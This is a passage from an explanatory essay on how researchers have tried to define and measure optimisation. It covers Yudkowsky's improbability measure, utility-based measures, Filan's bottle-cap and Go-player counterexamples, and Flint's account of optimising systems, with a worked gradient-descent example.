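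This objection seems weaker when we compare two cleaning robots in the same room, because we can agree on one default and see which robot scores higher. The right default for a superhuman AI is much less clear. The world without that AI might contain a slightly weaker one or no advanced AI at all, and the AI's score could differ enormously between these two defaults.

### Is the measure about the system or the observer?

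Garrett Baker, another participant in the discussion, makes the more basic objection that if the score depends on how unlikely we thought an outcome was, learning how a system works should make its results look less optimised. Someone who writes an optimisation algorithm, and so knows what result it will reach, would have to conclude that it isn't an optimisation algorithm.

A reply that uses Altair's definition of optimisation says that this objection misreads Yudkowsky. His measure is how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimiser, whether or not we believe there is one. Once we know that an optimiser is present, the outcome no longer surprises us, but it would still be just as surprising without one. The reply also distinguishes defining optimisation, as movement up an ordering, from measuring it. Yudkowsky's formula gives the amount of optimisation without defining it,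 much as length gives the size of an object without defining what an object is.

Baker was not satisfied, and compared the measure to defining atoms by how well the hypothesis "an atom is here" predicts the world. Another commenter thought that length belongs to the object itself in a way that a probability doesn't. The robot example partly answers these objections. The robot's score of 11 bits depends on our beliefs about the room without it, and the score rises if we become more certain that the room would have stayed untidy. If imaginary worlds seem too subjective, we can run a controlled experiment with two equally messy rooms and put the robot in only one.

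This answers Baker's original objection, but not a related one. Suppose an observer knows exactly how the room would turn out without the robot. If it would stay untidy, the default probability of a tidy room is 0 and the robot's score is infinite. If it would become tidy anyway, the score is 0. Intermediate scores require either some ignorance about the starting conditions or a collection of rooms with different starting conditions. Using a collection is more objective, but someone still has to decide which rooms to include.

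One participant hopes to avoid probabilities by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a full description of something. On this idea, which the participant is still working out, a system is being optimised if its state becomes simpler. This would make optimisation independent of what anyone knows. But a playwright who turns a blank page into *Hamlet* has surely optimised something, even though *Hamlet* is more complex than a blank page.

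### Why not use utilities?

Yudkowsky's measure uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. If three outcomes are equally likely by default, achieving the middle one scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits. The score is the same whether the middle outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A utility function contains the missing information, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a way to include it.

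Utilities are difficult to use for measuring optimisation because they have no natural zero or unit. If we add a constant to every utility, or multiply every utility by the same positive number, they still describe the same preferences, just as a temperature is the same whether we give it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A good measure of optimisation shouldn't change when we make either change to the utilities.

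*Towards Measures of Optimisation* first tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome. It calculates the fraction of the default expected utility above that minimum that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of this fraction. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, and the system achieves the best. The fraction is 10/19, which gives 0.93 bits. The score no longer depends on the choice of zero and unit for utility, but it now depends on the worst possible outcome. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of minus a million and no chance of happening raises the score to 1.58 bits, even though the system has done nothing differently.

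A sufficiently terrible extra outcome moves the score towards Yudkowsky's original one, as the example shows, because all the ordinary outcomes are almost equally far above the terrible one and their differences hardly count. The extra outcome therefore removes the information that the new measure was supposed to include. The post describes this problem slightly wrongly, claiming that such an outcome can make the score as low as we like, since almost all the expected utility then comes from avoiding it. The formula also fails on the case that motivated it. With only three outcomes, the middle one always scores 0, because the worst contributes nothing to the total.

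In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), Wentworth instead defines optimising a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe it in a particular code. The code gives shorter descriptions to states of the world with higher utility, and it can be chosen so that each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility is then the same as choosing the one that leads to the shortest expected description.

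This is a correct and perhaps illuminating way to restate utility maximisation, but it doesn't provide a scale, because the bits are just units of utility. If three states have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, their descriptions are about 3.46, 2.46 and 0.46 bits long, so moving from the worst to the best saves 3 bits. Multiplying all the utilities by ten leaves the preferences unchanged, but the same move then saves 30 bits.

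A commenter suggested that the unit might mean something in practice, because real systems don't always choose the best option. They may only choose better options somewhat more often, and the size of the utilities could represent how strongly they favour them. Someone asked where this number would come from, and nobody in the thread answered. Another proposal was to take the expected utility after optimisation and calculate how unlikely the default distribution would be to do as well. An improvement of one standard deviation on a bell curve would score about 2.7 bits. The proposer soon realised that this was Yudkowsky's measure again, since it uses only the order of the outcomes.

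### An impossibility result

The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (August 2023), approaches the problem from the other end. It lists the properties that a measure based on utility should have, and works out which formulas have them all. It assumes a finite set of outcomes, a default distribution, a distribution that results from the action, and a utility function. The formal requirements are:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities cause only small changes in the score.
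- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same constant to all utilities makes no difference.
- The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
- An action with higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
- If a coin toss decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

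The sixth requirement is modelled on information theory, where the information in a random source is an average over its possible messages. An informal seventh requirement is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". We would learn something from an interesting measure that we couldn't easily learn from utilities alone.

By the main theorem, a measure meets the six formal requirements only if it is the expected value of the same utility function with a new zero and unit. The coin-toss requirement means that the score must be an average of scores for individual outcomes. Higher expected utility always means a higher score, so these individual scores must rank all gambles in the same order as the utilities do. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and unit. The default distribution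 fixes the zero, because an action that changes nothing must score zero.

One measure of this kind divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. In the example with utilities of 0, 9 and 10, the default average is 6.33, so achieving the best outcome scores 0.37. This measure may be useful, but it isn't a new theory of optimisation.

"Impossibility" is therefore slightly too strong a word. It is possible to satisfy the six formal requirements, and the theorem doesn't rule out a clever choice of unit that would make the result interesting. The post calls the theorem only "moderately strong evidence" that all seven requirements conflict.

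The theorem doesn't refute Yudkowsky's measure either, which was never about utility and fails three of the six requirements. Its score is zero only if the worst outcome is certain, so an action that changes nothing usually gets a positive score, as the single random draw does. The measure can also rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees 3 scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between 0 and 4 scores 0.79 bits on average, although its expected utility is only 2.

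It is debatable whether a measure of optimisation should follow expected utility so closely. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* imagines someone who wants to maximise their income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher under the requirements, though the robbery may be harder to pull off. Someone defended the requirements in a reply, arguing that we might only want to credit useful optimisation. The two sides seem to be discussing different quantities, how difficult a result is to achieve and how good it is, and there is no obvious reason why one number should capture both.

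The post proposes dropping the coin-toss requirement, following a suggestion from Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the default distribution, for which the post uses a form of KL divergence. The amount of optimisation is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an equally high expected utility. Any further disturbance counts as wasted motion. Someone who keeps the worst of 1,024 draws gets no credit under this rule, despite greatly changing the distribution. When expected utility falls, the post adds a negative score whose size is the smallest disturbance that would restore it.

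This version meets the other five requirements, but it can produce surprising numbers. Raising a coin's chance of heads from 50% to 75% scores about 0.2 bits, and raising it to 99% scores about 2.3. Guaranteeing heads scores infinitely many bits, because the divergence becomes infinite when an outcome that was possible by default becomes impossible. The measure also doesn't specify how to add up optimisation over a series of steps, which the post recommends studying next.

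### How can a likely target be narrow?

All these proposals depend on comparing what happened with what would have happened by default. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) examines whether that comparison makes sense. An optimiser is supposed to hit a narrow target, and a narrow target is naturally defined as an improbable one. But if we know that a capable optimiser is aiming at the target, we should expect it to succeed, so the target becomes probable and no longer counts as narrow.

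The obvious measure is the probability that the target would have had without the optimiser, but this requires a principled way to describe the world without the optimiser. The post's researchers think this is easiest when we aren't sure that an optimiser is present, because our beliefs then already include the possibility that there isn't one. Even so, they doubt that this amounts to a definition. The target is narrow only if we assume that no optimiser exists, so a definition that requires narrowness seems to stop applying once we accept that one does.

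The doubt seems too strong if the default distribution stays fixed. We can know that the robot will tidy the room and still say that the room would almost certainly have stayed messy without it. It is harder to decide what to leave out of the default. *Meaning and Agency*, quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures*, discusses a friend who drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city. You can predict that you will arrive, though not which turns the friend will take. To measure the friend's optimisation power, you might compare the journey with one in which the driver turns at random at every junction. You don't expect the friend to drive like that, so to make the comparison you have to set aside your belief that the driver is competent while keeping everything else you know about the city, the car and the traffic.

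Removing the agent is easy when it is a driver, because we already know which part of the situation to leave out. The essay suggests that a general procedure would probably need some way to detect agents before it could remove them. If so, the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one. It is harder still to know what to remove when a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. If we take away the ball, nothing is left to roll, and if we flatten the valley, we change the surroundings as well as whatever was doing the optimising.

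## Why is a bottle cap not an optimiser?

If we could always agree on what would happen without a system, we might say that the system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were arranged randomly. In 2018 Filan argued against all definitions of this kind, among which he counted Yudkowsky's measure and a proposal by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld.

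Under a definition of this kind, making a quantity much higher is both sufficient and necessary for optimising it. Filan eventually found counterexamples to both claims.

### The cap and the liver

Filan's first example, which comes from Demski, is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. If the cap were missing or loose, or had a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate, or spill if someone knocked the bottle over. Suppose an open bottle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of still being full after a year. The cap then scores about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, almost as many as the robot that tidied a room. But Filan denies that the cap is optimising for anything. It is a rigid object, and the optimiser was whoever designed it to keep water in.

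Filan concedes that the bottle cap is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's full proposal. Yudkowsky calls something an optimiser only if no description that leaves out goals is better than one that includes them, and describing the cap as "a rigid object of this shape" is enough to predict everything it will do.

Filan is uncomfortable relying on this condition, however, because some systems fall short of their goals in complicated ways that are easy to predict from the source code. For example, the code of a chess program with several bugs predicts both its good moves and its blunders, while the hypothesis that it is optimising for checkmate predicts only the good moves. The code is the better predictor, but the program still seems to be optimising for checkmate. Filan also needs the condition to work for programmers who want to know whether they have written an optimiser, and it fails there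 because they have the source code.

One commenter on Filan's post accepted this consequence and claimed that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who don't fully understand the system. Someone else offered a counterexample, UCB, which is a short algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. UCB keeps an average of what each machine has paid, adds a bonus for machines it has seldom tried, and plays the one with the highest total. A person can understand and reproduce every step, yet UCB still looks like an optimisation algorithm.

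The liver is a harder case for Yudkowsky because it has no simple mechanical description. If Filan's liver stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be without one. Given how the rest of his body works, he can also hardly imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimises his bank balance, and more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

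Filan adds that this ordinary description is less precise than the financial one, a claim that puzzled a commenter. He may mean that someone who knew everything about the rest of the body could predict the liver's behaviour in detail by asking what would make its owner richest, whereas "it breaks down toxins" leaves most of the details open. If so, a goal can be short and predict a system's behaviour well, but still be the wrong goal.

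Filan thinks that his liver "sort of" optimises some aspects of digestion, and he couldn't earn money without digesting food. The liver is also a product of evolution, which favoured creatures that reproduce a lot. These facts are enough to explain why his income depends on his liver, without assuming that the liver has a financial goal.

A commenter suggested identifying the liver's goal by looking at how it produces its effects. The liver raises its owner's income only by keeping the owner healthy, so health is a better candidate for its goal than income. But the liver keeps people healthy only by changing their blood, and if we apply the same rule repeatedly, every object optimises for its own immediate physical effects. The commenter proposed to prevent this by penalising complicated goals. Most people would then choose "health" over a list of the liver's chemical tasks, because much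 of the list would be new to them, while a medical scientist would find the list simple enough and prefer it. The liver's goal would therefore depend on who was describing it, although Filan had hoped for an objective test.

Another proposal required an optimiser to sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and tend to respond in whichever way increases some quantity. The bottle cap fails because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver does not count as optimising a bank balance because it senses the blood, whose condition reveals very little about the balance. The proposal gets both cases right, but requiring a system to sense the thing it optimises is risky, because people who write wills are trying to influence events they will never observe.

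### Is the cap downstream of an optimiser?

The cap and the liver are both products of optimisation, so one commenter thought a small change could save the definition. The commenter suggested that if a quantity is much higher than it would be without some system, we should conclude only that the system is *downstream* of something that optimises the quantity. The cap is downstream of a designer who wanted to keep water in bottles.

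Someone replied that there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without natural selection or the earth's crust, but neither is downstream of anyone trying to increase the number of hotels in the chain. The liver is also not downstream of something that optimises its owner's income. The commenter then added that the optimiser must be among the system's causes. This deals with the hotels, since evolution and the earth's crust came long before the chain. Whether it deals with the liver is less clear, because people who want money also eat, which helps keep their livers going. The commenter expected that the definition would need further conditions.

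Even with the right conditions, a definition based on being downstream of an optimiser would define something other than an optimiser. We would need to know what an optimiser is before we could say what was downstream of one. The definition also wouldn't help programmers spot an optimiser in their own code, since every trained network is downstream of a training algorithm, whether or not the network itself optimises.

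### A cap that fights back

Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that has robotic arms, can manufacture whatever it needs, and aims only to stay on its bottle. On an undisturbed shelf, it keeps the water in about as well as an ordinary cap does. Removing either cap would have the same effect, so the definition doesn't distinguish between them. But anyone can unscrew the ordinary cap, while no human could expect to get the superintelligent one off. The commenter concluded that a genuine optimiser succeeds in a much larger set of circumstances, including when somebody opposes it.

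This is a better account of what the ordinary cap lacks, and Flint's definition relies on a similar idea. But it leaves open how to count circumstances. A critic pointed out that boulders outperform people at some tasks under realistic conditions. A boulder will nearly always do better at staying in the same place for a century, for example. The two caps are easy to compare because the superintelligent one succeeds in every circumstance where the ordinary one does, and in many others. A boulder and a person each succeed in some circumstances where the other fails, so we can't rank them without deciding how much each circumstance matters.

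### The Go player

The cap and the liver pass the test, although neither optimises the quantity in question. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes an optimiser that fails the test.

He adapts an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that people can be morally responsible for what they did even if they couldn't have done otherwise. Suppose a woman decides to shoot a man, and does so. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activated, so she seems fully responsible, even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

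In Filan's version, he is playing Go fairly well. He imagines what would happen after various moves and chooses ones that make him more likely to win. He doesn't know that Shin Jinseo, a famous Go master, is standing behind him. If Filan dies, vanishes or starts to play very badly, Shin will take over and play better than Filan would have.

Suppose Filan's side has a 60% chance of winning if he plays and a 99% chance if Shin plays instead. Removing Filan makes a win more likely, so by the definition he isn't optimising to win. This refutes the claim that making a quantity higher is necessary for optimising it. The definition also seems to imply that he is optimising to lose, since a loss is forty times as likely with him as without him. That is absurd, so the case is another counterexample to the claim that making a quantity higher is sufficient for optimising it.

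Filan thinks Flint's definition classifies this case correctly, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker than he is. An advantage of the definition is that it doesn't require us to imagine the game without the player.

### Did the player have a different goal?

A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* wasn't sure that the example succeeds. If Filan's only goal is for his side to win, he fails to optimise for that goal unless he lets Shin play. More often, people want to win by themselves or have fun, and Filan may be optimising hard for one of those goals. The definition gives the right answer for "winning by himself", since he can't do that if he isn't there.

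Without some limit on which goals we can attribute to people, this defence would let us say that everyone optimises perfectly for exactly what they do. The commenter would therefore require the goal to be simple to express in some background language, such as ordinary human concepts. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, has developed a formal criterion along these lines.

Simplicity doesn't help when the player is mistaken, as Filan is about being alone. He might gladly give up his seat to Shin if his side stood to win a large prize, so we can't assume he cares about winning by himself. The commenter recognised this weakness and described a clearer case.

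Alice has spent her whole life in a room with a single button. Pressing it destroys nice paintings, but people outside have deceived her into believing that it creates them, giving her seemingly exhaustive proof over the years. Alice likes paintings, so she presses the button regularly.

More paintings would survive without Alice, so the definition implies that she is optimising for their destruction. The simplicity requirement doesn't exclude this goal, because destroying paintings is about as simple a goal as creating them. The commenter says that a naive application of Kosoy's criterion would also make destruction her goal. Anyone who believed this would expect her to keep pressing the button after learning the truth, but she would surely stop. It is less obvious that she optimises for creating paintings, since she never creates any. Her case counts against the definition being sufficient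 either way, but it counts against the definition being necessary only if trying to create paintings is enough to count as optimising for that goal, whatever the actual effects.

The commenter proposes averaging over all the worlds Alice might be in, given what she has seen. When someone has been shown such thorough evidence that a button creates paintings, it usually does, so on average Alice creates more paintings than she destroys by pressing it. The same step would help with the Go player, because very few players have a master waiting to replace them. In nearly all the worlds that fit what Filan knows, his side would lose if he vanished.

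To calculate the average, we need a prior, which gives the probability of each possible world before any evidence. If we use the same prior for every agent, agents whose own priors differ from it will look silly. If we use each agent's own prior, we have to extract it from the agent, which requires knowing which concepts the agent uses to represent the world. Finding those concepts is called ontology identification, and the commenter thinks it is the core problem.

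Averaging could therefore fix the claim about necessity, at least for agents whose beliefs we know, but not the claim about sufficiency, because the cap and the liver are counterexamples that don't depend on anyone being mistaken. In almost any world, a cap keeps water in a bottle, and people without a working liver soon stop earning money. To exclude the cap and the liver, a definition has to require something besides a large difference to the outcome, such as success against opposition or a particular kind of internal process.

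Filan preferred to look inside the system. In a later review of his 2018 post, he still endorsed it and said it expressed his view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He thought the post's main contribution was to ask how to define optimisation while avoiding the counterexamples. As far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition that did this and worked without running the system, so he didn't think the post had started a fruitful public conversation. He thought its value, if any, was in changing how other people thought about optimisation. He may have underestimated its influence, since Hubinger and colleagues featured the bottle cap prominently when arguing for looking at a system's internals.

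## What is an optimising system?

Filan wanted to recognise optimisers by their internal workings. Two years later, in *The ground of optimization*, Flint proposed a definition based on how a system responds to disturbances. A system that keeps returning to its course after being disturbed may qualify, whatever it is made of and however it works inside.

### The definition, part by part

An optimising system tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations, called the target set, from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction. It must also keep tending towards the same target set despite perturbations, which are outside changes to the system while it is running.

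Flint imagines a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, lights, a power source, building materials, a blueprint and good reasons to follow it. The system is everything in the chamber, including the people. Its basin of attraction contains the arrangements in which the people are fit to work and the materials are usable, and its target set contains the much rarer arrangements in which the materials form the house on the blueprint. If we leave the chamber alone, it should eventually contain a house. If we go in at night, knock down a wall and hide some timber, the builders will find the timber and rebuild the wall the next day.

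The builders can't recover from every disturbance. If we scrambled the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, no builders would be left. Every basin has an edge beyond which the system can't recover, and Flint says that a system "dies" when it crosses that edge. He defines an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its own basin.

The definition leaves some details open, including how small the target set must be. In a reply to a commenter, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimisation by comparing the size of the target set with that of the set of possible starting configurations. A rock that stays wherever we put it, in an otherwise empty universe, would then score zero, because the configurations it ends up in are the same ones it could have started in.

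The commenter who proposed the rock example also complained that Flint never says what it means to evolve "towards" a set. If the system has to reach the set, as it does in most of Flint's examples, then a team building a house doesn't qualify if it runs out of bricks at the last wall. If getting closer is enough, we need a way to tell which of two unfinished houses is closer, and once we can rank configurations this way, it isn't obvious why we need a sharp boundary around the target set.

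The power in the sealed chamber will eventually run out, though. The house will decay, and after a very long time only a uniform gas will remain. So, strictly speaking, no physical system tends permanently towards a house. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring the tendency only up to some chosen time. He doesn't think the problem is very serious, since we say that a thermostat keeps a house warm without mentioning the heat death of the universe.

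### Disturbing a running program

The program that finds the square root of two is an optimising system simple enough to work through by hand. It minimises (x² − 2)² by gradient descent. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), so each step replaces the current estimate x with

x − 4ηx(x² − 2),

where η is the step size. With Flint's step size of 0.001, the program takes well over a thousand steps to finish. A step size of 0.05 gets close in about six. The table shows two runs with the larger step size, both starting at 1.0. In the disturbed run, someone replaces the estimate with 2.0 after the third step.

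| Step | Undisturbed run | Disturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1.334 | 1.334 |
| 3 | 1.393 | 1.393, overwritten with 2.000 |
| 4 | 1.410 | 1.200 |
| 5 | 1.413 | 1.334 |
| 6 | 1.414 | 1.393 |
| 7 | 1.414 | 1.410 |
| 8 | 1.414 | 1.413 |
| 9 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The slope at 2.0 is so steep that the next step overshoots to 1.2, a value the program has already passed through. The program then repeats its earlier path and reaches 1.414 three steps late. It does not detect the interference. Each step depends only on the current estimate, regardless of whether the previous step produced that number or someone changed it.

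Flint points out that this is unusual for software. If we overwrote a variable that a web server was using, the server would probably crash or return the wrong page. He also claims that a disturbed run will eventually give the same answer as an undisturbed one, down to the last bit. A commenter questioned whether the last digit would match, and Flint conceded that most numerical algorithms aren't quite that stable.

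### The edge of the basin

Flint says that the first guess can be any number whatsoever, and puts every number that the computer can represent into the basin of attraction. This is too strong. The square of −√2 is also 2, so the function has two equally low points, with a hump between them at zero. The program also takes longer steps where the slope is steeper, and far from zero the slope is very steep indeed. With Flint's own step size of 0.001, different starts lead to quite different results:

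| Start | Next estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.08, 5.23, … | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008, … | −√2 |
| 0 | none | stays at 0 |
| 16 | −0.256, −0.258, … | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.4, 13.5, … | √2 |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5, −225, … | grows without limit |

To find the boundaries, we can rewrite the rule so that, with this step size, each step multiplies the estimate x by 1.008 − 0.004x². The multiplier is positive when x is between about −15.87 and 15.87, so the estimate keeps its sign. Positive starts in this range therefore lead to √2 and negative starts lead to −√2, except for starts so close to zero that the program stops immediately because the slope is so slight. A start at exactly zero stays there because the slope at the top of the hump is zero.

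If the estimate starts beyond 15.87, the multiplier is negative and the first step jumps across zero. As long as the multiplier is greater than −1, the estimate lands closer to zero. The program then normally settles on one of the two roots, depending on how many times it jumps. The multiplier reaches −1 where x² = 502, or at about 22.4. An estimate starting there would alternate between 22.4 and −22.4 forever, and one starting further out would make longer jumps each time.

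The mistake doesn't invalidate the definition, which requires a basin but not an infinite one. Flint could restrict the starts to a range such as 0.01 to 15, or accept both roots as targets. But the basin depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as the step size. With a step size of 0.05, which looked much better in the first table, the program diverges from any start beyond about 3.46, and overwriting the estimate with 3.0 would send it to −√2.

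### Why leave out the optimiser?

It seems natural to call the program the optimiser and the number the thing it optimises. Flint doesn't object to this as a rough description, but his definition doesn't need it. When he discusses a computer running gradient descent, he insists on taking the configuration to be the physical state of the whole computer, rather than only the number in its memory. The number can't change itself. If we studied it alone, we would be studying an inert thing that something outside pushes around, and would have to bring in an optimiser to explain the pushing. (Flint's own account of the square-root program lists only the values of the estimate, so he doesn't always follow this advice.)

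His other reason is that the question of which part does the optimising often has no good answer. For example, earlier definitions seemed to classify Filan's liver as an optimiser of his income. Flint considers a person who is trying to make money, together with the rest of the economy. This whole system is an optimising system because it tends towards a high bank balance, as the person can get around a fairly wide range of obstacles. The liver is necessary for that tendency, but so are many other parts. Flint therefore refuses to answer yes or no to whether the liver is "the optimiser", and compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is the true source of its motion.

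Filan replied that he is happy to call the liver an optimiser, since it does various jobs reliably and helps to keep the body stable. His question was whether it optimises *his income*, and he thinks it doesn't. Flint's definition can support that answer if we apply it to a smaller system, made up of the liver and the blood. A healthy liver helps to bring the blood's chemistry back to normal when it changes, but carries on as before if a thief empties its owner's bank account. This system therefore tends towards normal blood chemistry and has no tendency towards wealth.

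Looking at the whole system also deals with the example of Filan's Go player. Against a weak enough opponent, the room as a whole tends towards a win for Filan's side from many positions. Removing Filan is then another perturbation, which the system can absorb better because the master is there.

The idea draws heavily on Demski and Scott Garrabrant's work on embedded agency, which examines what goes wrong when theorists treat an agent as separate from its environment. A real agent is made of the same kind of matter as its environment and obeys the same laws. Events in the world can therefore change how it thinks, and it can modify itself. In *Pitfalls of the agent model*, Flint (2021) later criticised the habit of viewing an AI system as a fixed policy that receives observations and returns actions.

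### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Having defined optimising systems, Flint compares them in three respects.

**Robustness** is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb, and how large they can be, while it still tends towards the same target set. If we move or push a ball in a valley, it will still end up at the bottom. But if we turn it into a cube, it won't roll, and if we put a wall across the slope, it will stop there.

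Adding a robot to get the ball to the bottom solves the problem of the wall, and probably that of the cube. Flint concludes that the ball and robot together are a more robust system, and so show a higher degree of optimisation. He imagines a series of systems between the ball alone and the ball with the robot, with no point at which optimisation suddenly begins.

The robot also adds new weaknesses. Changing a single bit in its memory might disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling down a hill. Disabling the robot may matter less than it seems, because gravity would still pull the ball downhill. A change that reversed the robot's goal would be worse, since the robot would then carry the ball uphill.

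This makes robustness hard to reduce to one number. The robot makes the system more robust to walls but adds a vulnerability through its memory cells, and Flint gives no rule for weighing one against the other. A commenter argued that we can't sensibly weigh them without first knowing which part of the system does the optimising. Switching off a powerful AI is a tiny physical change, but we wouldn't conclude that the AI had been optimising weakly. If the commenter is right, measuring robustness may require identifying the optimiser, which Flint left out of the definition.

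**Duality** is how far we can divide a system into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. The ball and robot divide easily. We can move the ball far without stopping the robot from doing its job, but small changes inside the robot may stop it from working. Similarly, the square-root program still works after large changes to its estimate, but if we overwrite the step size with 1, the estimate goes from 1 to 5, then to −455, then to about 377 million.

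A tree is the opposite case. Flint imagines one in a sealed region 100 metres across, with fertile soil and suitable air. Nearly all possible arrangements of the atoms in this region are a haze of gas, but the system tends towards a full-grown tree from any arrangement that includes a living tree or a viable seed. The target set has many members, because the pattern of branches can vary, but it is a minute fraction of all the arrangements. The tree keeps growing if we move the soil, strip some leaves or cut off a branch. In Flint's example, it even grows a new trunk after being cut down at the base.

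Flint concludes that a tree does not divide into an optimiser and something optimised. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it isn't part of the sealed region and doesn't make this particular tree grow. DNA is a better candidate for the optimiser, because it stays much the same throughout the tree's life and small changes to it can be disastrous. But every cell has its own copy, so damaging a few copies makes little difference. DNA also does nothing without the rest of the cell, which needs the water and energy that the whole tree collects. If we expect the tree to have a central mind with intentions, Flint thinks, we are projecting an inaccurate picture of ourselves onto it.

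The part of a system that does the optimising may itself be robust, so an optimiser can't be defined as the fragile part of a system that copes well with changes to everything else. A commenter gave the example of a well-built AI, which might keep running when a server failed or a disk became corrupted, and perhaps even with minor bugs in its own code. Flint agreed, and said he would like to see AI systems whose core returns to a stable state after damage, as a tree does.

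A system is **retargetable** if a microscopic change can give it a different target set and leave it just as robust. The robot is retargetable, because changing a few memory cells could make it take the ball somewhere else. So is the square-root program. If we replace the 2 in its slope formula with a 3, it will find the square root of three instead, and the outer edge of its basin will barely move.

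The ball on its own isn't retargetable, because a microscopic change can't move the bottom of the valley. Flint places the tree between systems that are retargetable and systems that aren't. For a large tree to grow leaves of a different shape, all its cells would need the same genetic change at once. An embryo in a seed has far fewer cells, so a much smaller change would be enough at that stage.

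Flint suggests that retargetability may point to something like an agent. If we can find the small changes that alter a system's target, and one of the possible targets is something we want, we can use the system for our own purposes. A participant in another LessWrong discussion wanted to make retargetability a condition of optimisation. They did not count water flowing downhill as an optimisation process because it lacks retargetability, unlike natural selection, which can take a population in a new direction when its environment changes. By that standard, though, digging a ditch would retarget the water. Flint avoids this problem by requiring the change to be *microscopic*.

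These descriptions are informal, but researchers can make them exact for simple enough systems. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Vika and Kumar define robustness and retargetability for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. They think the same approach would probably work in most settings where an agent is part of the world it acts on.

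### What doesn't count?

A definition that admits trees and balls might seem to admit everything, but Flint excludes several systems.

The first is a table of moving billiard balls. Friction will eventually bring them to rest, but if we move one of the balls along the way, they will normally come to rest somewhere else. An optimising system doesn't have to withstand every kind of perturbation, but according to Flint the billiard balls don't withstand any. He takes the target to be a particular final arrangement, and with a different target the balls might count as an optimising system.

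A satellite orbiting the Earth is not an optimising system either, for another reason. A small push to a satellite has small, predictable effects, unlike a small push to colliding billiard balls, but the satellite moves into a slightly different orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one. Flint complicates this answer later in the essay, where he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that settles into a repeating loop of target states. His first answer is better, because the satellite repeats its path but does nothing to get back to it after a push.

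A bottle cap doesn't make a bottle of water an optimising system, because the target set is no smaller than the basin. Flint takes the configuration to be the positions of the water molecules. If they all start inside the capped bottle, they stay inside, but they don't move from a larger set of positions into a smaller one. Flint compares this to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay stuck together. He adds that the cap won't bring back a molecule placed outside the bottle, though he recognises that this is the same point. In the comments, he accepts that a container would be an optimising system, much like a ball rolling downhill, if it let water evaporate from anywhere inside it and condensed it all in the middle.

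Flint says the universe as a whole is either not an optimising system or an extremely weak one. It is heading for maximum entropy, a state in which matter and energy are spread almost evenly. If this state is the target, the target set fills almost the entire basin, because nearly all possible configurations of the universe are already like that. The only exceptions are extremely unusual configurations, such as those with stars and galaxies.

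He also excludes a neural network that identifies faces in images by passing each image through its layers once, but doesn't work through this case as he does the others.

Flint is willing to include some strange systems. When a commenter asked whether putting a huge black hole in the middle of a galaxy would create a system that optimises for a huge black hole, Flint said it would. He compared it to the ball in the valley, since a black hole doesn't respond in any interesting way to obstacles, and admitted that his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency.

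### How does this differ from Yudkowsky's approach?

Flint says his account differs from Yudkowsky's in two ways. Yudkowsky starts with a mind that has preferences and looks at the part of the world it has affected, while Flint starts with a whole system, which need not contain a mind. Yudkowsky also judges whether optimisation is happening by how improbable the outcome is, whereas Flint judges it by how robustly the system tends towards that outcome.

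A well-shuffled pack of cards could, in principle, come out in perfect order. For someone who wanted exactly that order, the result would score about 226 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Flint would not call the shuffling an optimising system, because one more shuffle would destroy the order and nothing would restore it. The ball in the valley scores close to zero bits for reaching the bottom, because it is almost certain to get there if our default is that gravity works as usual. Flint nevertheless counts this as a weak kind of optimisation, because the ball still reaches the bottom after a push.

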